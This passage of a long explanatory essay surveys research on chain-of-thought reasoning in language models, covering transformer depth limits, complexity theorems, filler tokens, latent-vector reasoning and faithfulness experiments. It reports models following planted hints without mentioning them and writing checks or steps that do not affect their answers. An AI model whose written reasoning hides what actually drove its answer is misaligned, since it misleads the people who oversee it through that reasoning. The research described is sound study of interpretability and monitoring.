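He illustrates (2) with a stolen bicycle. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 192 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's clothes and the colour of the sky. A system that had to predict the rest of the video would have to account for those details, but a system working with the sentence could go straight to working out how the bicycle's owner will get home.

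Rothschild says that (1) would be refuted if, for example, a system with no training in language could learn new video games as quickly as a person. In a May 2026 note, he says that newer systems, including models that learn from video, wouldn't change his basic argument. A better test would compare systems that differ only in whether they were trained with language, as Lupyan and colleagues recommend. Current systems differ in many other ways, including how much people have spent on them.

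Step (3) is harder to accept. A model trained on text learns a great deal about bicycles as well as English, and Rothschild says that the benefit comes from the information and not from the language alone. This is evidence that the model learns from language, but it may reason in a different medium, since it works with long lists of numbers between reading one word and producing the next. Rothschild could reply that the problem and the answer are still in words, and that the economy of words makes the problem manageable. That is a good reason to think that language makes reasoning easier for a model, but the model reasons in words only if its later steps also depend on them.

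Rothschild is cautious about extending his claims from models to people, because models have far more text to learn from than any person, and people come to recognise objects, agents and causes partly without language. He accepts that his view is compatible with the claim that no tested form of thought requires language. He thinks language makes some inferences much easier, and that it may be important to human thought if people have no general inner code before they learn to speak. The experiments on aphasia don't rule this out, because the people in them had spoken a language for decades before they lost it.

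## What written steps do in a language model's computation

Engineers know every route by which a step written by a language model, such as "six" in an arithmetic problem, can affect later steps, because they designed the network. From the design, they can work out what a written step could contribute, though they don't know in advance which routes a trained model will use on a given problem. Nobody can yet trace how a silent "six" affects the next step of a person's mental arithmetic.

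### Layers and positions

Almost all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer gives each token in its input a position and a *vector*, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers, say 60. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using *attention* to bring in information from other positions. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The updated vectors are the model's *activations*. The top layer's activation at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

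Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define this design mathematically. In simplified form, the activation at position i after layer k is

h(i, k) = F(h(1, k − 1), …, h(i, k − 1))

where F is the calculation that layer k performs. So a layer uses results only from the layer below, and only from its own position or earlier ones. Suppose a calculation has 61 steps, and each step takes at least one layer and needs the result of the step before. It won't fit into one forward pass of a 60-layer model. A longer input doesn't help, because it adds positions and not layers. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) makes the same point about the network as a whole: attention is parallel computation, and the depth of the calculation stays the same however long the text gets.

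### From one token to the next

Each token that the program adds to the text gets its own position, and its vector enters the bottom layer in the next pass. Activations at earlier positions don't depend on later positions, so the program normally stores what it needs from them instead of recomputing it. At each layer, the new position can use the stored results from the layer below.

A result can therefore reach a later position in two ways. Suppose the 60-layer model is multiplying 47 by 36 and works out 1410 in layer 40. Later positions can read it from the stored activations, but only from layer 41 upwards, which leaves 20 layers for the rest of the calculation. Alternatively, the model can write "1410". The numeral then enters the next pass at the first layer, so all 60 layers can use it.

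The top layer at one position can affect the bottom layer at the next only through the chosen token. No layer uses results from a layer above it, and the top layer's activation only produces the probabilities. Anything in that activation that doesn't change which token the program picks has no effect on later positions.

But the model can also carry information forward outside the text. While it is writing that it will split 36 into 30 and 6, its middle layers might already have worked out 282. Later positions could use that number before it appears in the text, and a reader would see no sign of it.

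The stored activations depend entirely on the text and the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. If the program deleted the activations and kept the text, it could recalculate them and continue from the same place. The person with the pencil is different, because her page of working isn't enough to reconstruct the state of her brain.

The text also records which token was picked, which the activations leave open. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the calculation inside the model is deterministic, but the program often picks the token partly at random. If "1410" has a probability of 0.9 and "1470" has 0.1, the later passes depend on which one the program adds to the text.

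Reasoning models work in the same way. Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that their reasoning is ordinary text in the same stream as the answer, with special markers that let software show the two separately or hide the reasoning.

### Five cups

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in the first and second places, then the second and third, the first and fifth, and the third and fourth. A model that writes the order after each swap would produce:

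ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → ECADB → ECDAB

To write each new order, the model needs only the previous order and the next swap. Every step is the same small computation, so a model with enough layers to do it once can do it 4,000 times.

If the model has to give the final order immediately, it must combine all the swaps within its layers. Instead of going through them one at a time, it could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would take ten rounds for about 1,000 swaps. The number of rounds grows very slowly as swaps are added, but the number of layers stays fixed. With four cups or fewer, a cleverer method takes a fixed number of rounds for any number of swaps. Nobody has found such a method for five cups, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

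### How power grows with the number of steps

Complexity theorists express this in terms of circuits. *TC⁰* is, roughly, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The number of components can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and some components can output the majority value of their inputs. *NC¹* also includes problems that need a number of layers that grows slowly with the input's length, as the method of pairs does. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC¹.

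Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a transformer with no written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. So it can't track the cups for every number of swaps unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Merrill and Sabharwal then asked how much a transformer gains from writing steps first:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
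| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the order of the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine is in one of a fixed number of states and changes state as it reads each symbol. The cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track them. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. In the logarithmic case, Merrill and Sabharwal left open the possibility of a small gain, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter result, that these transformers stay within TC⁰ when they use the usual kind of attention.

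The general result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where CoT(t) is the class of problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps, and the right-hand side leaves out some smaller factors. Anything that a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can do in t steps, a transformer can do with t written steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can do whatever the transformer does in roughly t² + n² steps.

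To prove the left-hand part, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a transformer that imitates a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text never contains a copy of the tape, so to work out the symbol at the machine's present location, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol written then.

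This is difficult because attention computes averages, not totals. A machine that is four squares from its starting point has an average move of 4/10 after ten moves and 4/20 after twenty, though it is in the same place. Merrill and Sabharwal rescale the vectors so that the two match. The calculation needs the tokens, but it also needs the network to combine many of them at once, because no single line contains the state of the tape.

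### The assumptions behind the theorems

The theorems are about idealised transformers. To show what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each attention mechanism gives equal weight to some positions and none to the others, that a position can't attend to itself, and that the network scales its activations in a slightly unusual way. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these assumptions, but they depend on the precision of the model's numbers, which Merrill and Sabharwal allow to increase slowly with the length of the text.

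The results also rely on unproved conjectures. The result about the cups assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Theorems about harder problems, such as whether a network of one-way streets connects two places, need similar conjectures about larger classes. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P. If the two are equal, which is unlikely, the comparison with TC⁰ wouldn't show that written steps add any power.

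AI systems have since settled many open problems in complexity theory, but apparently not these. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that OpenAI released in October, includes a proof that random choices don't help a computer with very little memory, but no proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), also from November, still calls TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ a conjecture.

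Another open condition concerns context-free languages, which include languages with brackets nested inside brackets. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about n written steps aren't enough to recognise all of them unless some method can do so in roughly n² time. The best known method takes as long as multiplying matrices. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's October results reduced that time to about n^2.25, which is still more than n².

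Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024 that, for any fixed number of layers, there is a task of applying one function after another that a transformer can't do in a single pass unless its vectors grow very large as the input gets longer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes these lower bounds as unconditional, meaning that they don't depend on an unproven conjecture. Like the results that do depend on one, they support the conclusion that written steps can make up for a lack of layers, though for different tasks.

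### What the theorems leave open

The theorem is about inputs of every possible length, so we can infer very little from it about 40 swaps. The method of pairs would take six rounds for 40 swaps and 20 rounds for a million, so a 60-layer network might have enough layers for either. But training may not produce a network that uses such a method. *Learning to Read Events* notes that trained models learn shortcuts that work for the lengths they saw in training and fail for longer ones. It also warns that the theorem doesn't establish the cause of errors on any particular input.

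Small transformers perform poorly on this task. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), networks with two and six layers got at most 14.4 per cent of sequences of 40 rearrangements of five items completely right, even though they had trained on sequences of that length. The two-layer network may have been too shallow. It is harder to tell whether six layers were also too few or training failed to find a solution.

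The theorems also don't require the steps to be in English. The model could number the 120 orders and write "87" instead of "ECDAB". It could even use a different sentence about the weather in Lyon for each order, as long as it did so consistently, though a reader who took the sentences literally would learn nothing about the cups. The steps work if the token the model writes depends on the current order and the next pass responds to it correctly.

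The theorems support the view that written steps can be more than a record, but they give no reason to trust the steps' content. A system can also track the order of events outside the text. *Learning to Read Events* describes a system in which a language model reads each event and a separate exact method combines them.

### Dots in place of words

Extra tokens can help even when they are all the same. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers on problems such as whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Some of the networks had to answer immediately, and others were given a row of dots first. The networks with dots could solve problems that the others couldn't, but they needed special training to learn to use the dots.

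The dots give the network extra positions at which to compute. The network has many groups of three items to check, and no check depends on the result of another, so it can do different checks at different dots and combine the results at the end. The dots don't need to mean anything, because all the useful information is in the activations at their positions.

Each dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom for the next pass. Even a very long row of dots therefore leaves a transformer within TC⁰. The dots let the model do more work in parallel, but a long series of dependent steps still has to fit within the layers. Writing the order of the cups gives the model extra positions and also lets it start the next step from the last result.

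In an early test, commercial models did no better with dots than without any written steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found a benefit in newer, much larger models that nobody had trained to use dots. Its test problems included systems of equations and a two-step question about the position of a letter. Several kinds of filler worked, and more filler helped up to a point, but the benefit levelled off and then declined with very long strings.

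If a model gives better answers after writing an ordinary chain of thought, part of the improvement could come from the extra positions rather than from what the text says. When dots help in this way, their positions are part of the computation, although the dots as symbols contribute nothing. Someone reading the page can't see what the model computes at those positions.

### Vectors in place of words

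A model can also send results back to the bottom layer without using words. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced *Coconut*, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the top-layer activation directly into the bottom layer on the next pass instead of turning it into a token first.

A model can carry much more information into its next pass by feeding back an activation instead of a token. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, choosing one conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the activation is a list of thousands of numbers. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) suggests that a vector might also keep options open. In a maze, a model that writes "left" has committed to going left, but a vector might represent both "left" and "right" for the next pass.

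*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) compares methods including Coconut and SoftThinking, which falls between words and free vectors. SoftThinking feeds back a mixture of the vectors for several tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The input to the next pass might be 70 per cent "left" and 30 per cent "right". This input is made from the vectors of English words, but it isn't a sentence in any language.

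Coconut provides the serial steps that the theorems are about, so in principle those steps don't require words. The evidence that Coconut's vectors carry out these steps in practice is weaker. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that disturbing the vectors had little effect on the model's later reasoning. It concludes that they serve mainly as placeholders, much like dots, and that Coconut's better scores may come from shortcuts in the test problems. *The Weight of Silence*, a study of models trained on chess, also argues that the trained weights deserve more of the credit than the vectors. These findings are about particular models, and a better training method might produce vectors that carry real intermediate results.

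Coconut also learns from written steps. According to *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025), its training begins with examples that include written steps, and each stage then replaces one more of these steps with vectors, starting from the beginning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares Coconut with CODI, which trains a model reasoning in vectors to match the internal states it has when it writes out its steps. Like a person, a model that has learned from words doesn't have to use them to solve a problem.

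### Whether the text is an input or a state

For a single forward pass, the text so far is an input. But a model usually needs many passes to produce an answer, and over the whole series the text is also an intermediate state of the computation. For example, one pass produces the written order "ECADB" and the next one starts from it.

A computer's memory does no arithmetic, but it still counts as part of the computer's calculation. If the model relies on the written order, "ECADB" has the same role, even if only the passes compute anything and the text merely connects them. The case for counting it as part of the process is stronger than the case for a pencilled numeral, because a person who looks away from her page still has a brain that is busy with the problem. Between two passes, the model has only the text and the stored activations, which the program could recalculate from the text.

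This claim about computation doesn't settle whether the computation is thinking, and it may not apply to everything a model writes. Each token enters the next pass by design, but the model may not use it. Given four swaps, a 60-layer model might write all the intermediate orders correctly and still work out its final answer directly from the list of swaps. To find out, someone would have to change one of the written orders and see whether the answer changed.

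## Whether the meaning of the written steps affects the answer

Suppose someone asks a language model to multiply 47 by 36 and adds, "A professor thinks the answer is 1752." The model writes that 47 × 30 is 1470 and that 47 × 6 is 282, adds the two and answers 1752. Without the remark, it would have written 1410 and answered 1692. There are three things to ask about the written steps:

- **Did the text cause the answer?** If changing the written 1470 to 1410 changes the answer to 1692, it did.
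- **Did it do so through its content?** If the answer follows the number in the text, and stays the same when the line becomes "thirty forty-sevens make 1470", it probably did.
- **Does the text mention everything that mattered?** It doesn't, because the professor doesn't appear in it.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a chain of thought describes what produced the answer. The steps in this example are only partly faithful. The model got 1752 by adding 1470 and 282, but the text doesn't explain where the wrong number came from.

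If a model worked out 1692 within its layers and wrote the long multiplication anyway, every line would be correct arithmetic, but the text would be unfaithful. If it used sentences about the weather in Lyon to track the five cups, the text would cause the answer, but not through the sentences' English meaning. So an experiment that answers one of the three questions may leave the others open.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

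Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged about four sentences. In one test, the researchers cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If it gave the same answer with no steps as with all of them, the steps probably came too late to affect it.

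The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. The model already got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right without any steps, so the steps could add little. On the algebra problems, writing steps raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent.

Written steps can also affect the answer without improving it. When the model had to choose the best ending for a passage, writing steps lowered its score from 71 to 66 per cent. Testing only for better scores would have missed this effect.

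In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. One problem said that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or 7.2 per cent. After the second model changed the 24 to 20, the first model carried the error into its calculation and got 6 per cent. This wasn't among the options, so it picked 4.67 per cent.

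Inserting mistakes in the reasoning generally changed answers most on the same sets of questions as cutting it did. But when a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have corrected the mistake in a later line, which would mean it was using the text closely.

To test whether the exact wording mattered, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the steps without seeing the question, and the scores hardly changed. They also replaced the steps with rows of dots, which didn't help at all, although dots do help some newer models. The content of the steps is therefore the most likely reason they helped this model, since neither a code hidden in the wording nor the extra room for computation explains it.

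Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate test on addition, models relied less on the steps when the sums were easier. Both results suggest that a model relies on its written steps when it can't get the answer without them, so whether the text matters depends partly on how hard the question is for that model.

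In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut off newer reasoning models partway through their reasoning. Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, though the sentence would still be true if they all did. Compared with answering without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 37 percentage points more often when it had to answer after 128 tokens of reasoning, and 22 points less often after 1,024 tokens. Writing out their full reasoning made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally.

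The answer was therefore not fixed before the model wrote the text. But cutting the text short removes both content and positions at which the model can compute, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the content.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show it half the time. The player presses buttons for up to 15 rounds and then says which one shows red most often. When eight models reasoned at greater length, their losses from poor final judgements fell by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poorly chosen presses fell by only 3.0. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more tokens before each press than before its final judgement, so the number of tokens can't easily explain the difference. Nobody edited the reasoning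 text, however, so the result is only indirect evidence that its content helped.

### Planted hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a few solved examples that biased them towards a particular answer, for instance by repeating the same answer choice. In some cases, a model gave the suggested answer but wrote an explanation that didn't mention the examples. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models can also use a hint without acknowledging it. Many researchers concluded that chains of thought are unfaithful.

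Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this conclusion confuses a false account with an incomplete one. They first repeated the standard experiment, in which a model answers a question, then answers it again with an added hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The hints were of three kinds: a remark that a Stanford professor favours the option, a line of metadata that indicates it, and black squares that mark the right answers in some solved examples and the suggested answer in the question.

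Three small models left out the hint in at least 80 per cent of these cases. They almost never mentioned the metadata or the squares. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, also left out most hints, though on one set of questions the rate fell as low as 65 per cent.

These texts plainly don't mention everything that mattered. Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether they nevertheless helped to produce the answer. They separated two routes by which a hint could have its effect. Let p(question, text) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option when it reads that question followed by that chain of thought. Then

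direct effect = p(hinted question, original text) − p(plain question, original text)

indirect effect = p(plain question, new text) − p(plain question, original text)

The new text is what the model wrote after reading the hint. In the multiplication example, a researcher would measure the indirect effect by removing the professor's remark but keeping the line with 1470. If the probability of 1752 rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the remark would have influenced the answer partly through the text, even though the text doesn't mention the professor.

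The indirect effect of the professor's hint was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata, perhaps because a model can copy the option, while the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. So written steps that omit a hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer.

An indirect effect doesn't show that the reasoning in the texts affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues observed that their own model almost always stated its final answer in the last few lines of its chain of thought. A model that read only those lines and repeated the answer would also show an indirect effect, even if the earlier steps made no difference. Removing the stated answer and keeping the steps would be a better test of the reasoning.

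Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 chains of thought for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 0.9 for one small model but below 0.5 for the other two. They take this to mean that many of the shorter accounts were incomplete rather than false. But if the hint influenced an answer, a text that omits it is still misleading about why the model gave that answer, even if another of the 16 texts mentions it.

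They reply that the rate barely rose for the black squares and the metadata in the small models, although it should have risen if mentions were just luck. This suggests that some influences are easier for models to put into words than others. A text that leaves out the decisive influence still doesn't explain the answer well.

A language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and it often disagreed with the researchers. The researchers repeated two of their tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the results were much the same. The hint test is therefore a good test of whether a text is complete. A text can fail it and still cause the answer, just as a doctor can reason carefully from symptoms to a diagnosis without noticing that a colleague's remark made her look for those symptoms.

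### Resampling single sentences

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined which sentences matter most in long chains of thought. The study took ten mathematics problems that a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and analysed one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at each. These 20 texts averaged 144 sentences.

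For each sentence, they had the model finish the text 100 times with the sentence in place, and 100 times from the point just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence there. They kept the cases in which the new sentence had a different meaning and compared the final answers:

importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If the model ended with 19 in 80 attempts with the original sentence but in only 30 without it, the sentence would get a high score.

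Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, mattered more than calculations. But when the researchers made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect.

One of the problems, which asks how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666, helps explain the difference. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, and the model started with that answer. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. Suppose the model then writes, "Let me check by converting the number to decimal." This sentence contains no result, so it would hardly change the answer if the model had to give one immediately. But it largely determines which calculations come next, and those could reveal the mistake. If someone removed one of the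 calculations instead, the model would probably write it again.

The replacements differed in meaning from the originals, so this is better evidence about the effect of meaning than cutting the text short. It isn't conclusive, because a sentence with a different meaning also has different words, and a program measured the difference in meaning. The problems were also hard but not impossible for the model, and its steps are most likely to matter on problems like these.

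A later study, *Thought Branches* (2025), found that reasoning models often write an idea again after researchers remove the sentence that states it. The study therefore measured how many times the researchers had to remove an idea before it stopped coming back, and what happened to the answer when the idea was missing from the whole text. Deleting an important idea once can make little difference, because the model restores it.

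### Steps that make no difference

Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that many written steps have almost no effect on the answer. The latest results in their study, *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), cover models from 2026.

They altered the numbers in a step slightly, added the words "The final result is", and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

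score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The two measurements are useful because a step can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a text includes the line "47 × 30 = 1410" and later repeats 1410 in a check. Altering the check may not change the answer while the earlier line is intact, because the model can get the number from that line. If the earlier line is wrong, the model might reach the right answer because of the check.

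Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if altering it changes the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of at most 0.005). On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative. The figure was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and effective steps were mixed together in the same texts.

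Some of the checks also had no effect on the answer. In one example, the numbers before a check were wrong and the check itself was right, but the model didn't use it and gave the wrong answer. A line that begins with "check" therefore doesn't always show that the model was verifying its work, though a reader would take it that way.

The researchers then deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and the model's accuracy barely fell. It fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. They also trained a smaller model on 300 of the shortened texts. Its chains of thought on new problems from the same set shrank from an average of 732 tokens to 488, and it still got 88 per cent of the answers right.

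These results make it hard to maintain that every line of a chain of thought is part of how the model gets its answer. But the scores probably make too many steps look useless, for three reasons:

- **Redundancy.** A text may contain the same result in several places, and a model may use whichever is available. Altering one copy then does little. The second measurement catches some of these cases, but Zhao and colleagues accept that their method can miss causal routes.
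- **Plans.** The method asks for an answer immediately after each step, so it doesn't count the influence that a step would have had on later steps. The planning sentences that Bogdan and colleagues found so important are likely to get low scores for this reason.
- **Easy problems.** A model that can solve a problem without steps has little use for them. The larger models in the study may have needed fewer of the steps they wrote.

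The deletions avoid part of the difficulty with plans, because they were made after the text was complete. But someone who has solved a problem can often cross out half of her working and leave enough for a reader to reach the answer, even if she needed the crossed-out lines to find the rest.

Zhao and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' activations that distinguishes steps with high scores from decorative ones. When they added this pattern while a model read a check that it would otherwise have ignored, the model followed the check and corrected its answer in up to about half of the cases. So whether the same words affect the answer can depend on how the network processes them.

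### Training on the wrong steps

If the steps help because of what they mean, then training a model on meaningless steps should make it worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained small networks from scratch to write the steps of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path, and then the path. Each step has an exact meaning, such as adding a particular square to the list of squares to explore, so a program can check whether the steps are valid. This is very difficult with pages of English.

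They trained other networks on the same mazes and paths, but gave each maze the steps from a different one. These steps had the right form but no connection to the problem. The networks in this table all learned from 500,000 mazes without loops:

| Steps in the training data | Paths correct, same type of maze | Paths correct, cave-like maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct steps | 79.9% | 0.0% |
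| Steps from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

So steps from the wrong maze helped about as much as correct ones. In another experiment, which used a different type of training maze, the networks that learned from mismatched steps scored 95.4 per cent on the caves, compared with 62.1 per cent for the others.

Even the networks with correct training sometimes wrote invalid steps and then a correct path. For the hardest mazes, only about half of the correct paths came after valid steps. Further training that rewarded correct paths didn't reliably make valid steps more common. In one network, it raised accuracy from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of correct paths with valid steps fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

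Performance was worst when the training data mixed correct and mismatched steps. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that performance depends on the steps following a consistent pattern, whether or not the pattern means anything. The mismatched steps may also have let the networks do more computation before answering, as filler dots can.

The experiment shows that intermediate tokens can be very useful without having the meaning a reader would give them. It doesn't show that a network trained on correct steps ignores their meaning, because the two networks may have learned to work differently. Testing this would require altering the steps that the correctly trained network writes and checking whether its path changes accordingly.

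The test of validity is also strict, because one wrong operation makes a whole sequence invalid even if the network used the rest of it. A student who makes a mistake in one line of a proof and recovers in the next may still have reasoned her way to the conclusion.

### The case against calling the steps reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, build a general argument on these results. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They accept that intermediate tokens make models better at solving problems. What they deny is that people can rely on the ordinary meaning of the tokens to understand how a model reached its answer. In outline, they argue:

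1. If the steps were reasoning in the sense that readers suppose, they would lead to the answer in a logical way.
2. In the cases where researchers can check, valid steps and correct answers often come apart.
3. Training on irrelevant or incorrect steps can help as much as training on correct ones.
4. So people shouldn't assume that readable steps are the reasoning behind the answer.

Making the steps readable can have drawbacks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero that mixed English and Chinese in its steps. When the company trained a version to write more readable steps, the model's answers became less accurate. In one study, seeing the steps also made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

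DeepSeek's model sometimes wrote "aha" in the middle of a solution. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that nothing similar can be true of the model, since the next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token of input.

This argument does not rule out the possibility that the model's activations during a pass register that an earlier line is wrong and make "aha" likely for that reason. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens, and the ignored checks in the study by Zhao and colleagues are a good reason not to assume it does.

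As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the steps as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer | problem + added tokens) > P(correct answer | problem)

In Quanta, Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where the choice of words hardly matters. But the inequality is true of any text that helps, including a correct proof of the first half of a theorem, so it doesn't show whether the added tokens help because of their content. The content of the mismatched maze steps clearly isn't why they help. In the problem about televisions, changing one percentage changed the next calculation, as we would expect if the content mattered.

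Defenders of written reasoning often reply that the critics study small or unusual models. The objection is fair for the maze networks, which had about 380 million parameters and never learned English. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on the mazes, but that model is still small. According to Quanta, every researcher it interviewed accepted that negative findings about smaller open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

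The study of decorative steps included a model with over a trillion parameters, so model size alone can't explain away its findings. Outsiders can't easily repeat such experiments on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't publish the raw chains of thought. In May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that anyone can look at the chain of thought and that the model reasons as a human would. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can use it to check that the argument works, but not to determine which of the original tokens led to it.

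A better reply is that a model may be unable to settle the answer before it writes anything if the problem takes more successive steps than the model has layers. The results on addition and the large effect of written steps on algebra fit this. The maze networks are a partial exception, because they became much better at a hard task with steps whose content was useless. So a model may need intermediate tokens without using their ordinary meaning.

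The warning against trusting readable steps is sound, because the experiments show that a reader can't tell which lines affect the answer just by looking. But they also show that the content of the steps does affect the answer in some models, on some problems and in some lines, so they don't support the general claim that it has no effect.

### Descriptions from outside the computation

Some researchers have tried to put a model's activations into words directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation and writes a short description in English. The other, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstructed one, training the two copies reduces

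‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between them. For three of Anthropic's models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

In one experiment, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's description included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

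That is good evidence that the description had picked out something the model was using. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to make sense. They are in readable English because the verbalizer first learns from summaries of text and a penalty keeps it close to that style.

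These descriptions, like chains of thought, may be unfaithful. But the model that writes the couplet never reads the description, and would write the same couplet if nobody had produced one. In the experiment with "mouse", the researchers had to turn the edited words back into numbers before the edit could have any effect. A line in a chain of thought, by contrast, automatically becomes part of the input to the next forward pass.

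A description of an activation could therefore be completely accurate and still be only a record. In the professor example, by contrast, the product 1470 is wrong and the text doesn't explain where it came from, but the model used it to reach its answer. If someone pasted a verbalizer's description into the model's chain of thought, the description would become an input like any other line, and the same experiments could show whether the model used it.

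## Whether a language model's words have content for the model

When a language model writes "1410" while multiplying 47 by 36, its readers take the numeral to stand for the product of 47 and 30. An experiment that changes the numeral can show that the model's answer depends on it, but leaves open whether the numeral has any meaning for the model or only for the people who read it.

The text a model writes and the activations that produce it could both have content, or only one of them could. A photocopier that copies a page of long multiplication produces meaningful numerals, though nothing inside the copier is about numbers. A model that does part of a sum while writing a row of meaningless dots might have activations that represent numbers.

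### Words that inherit their reference

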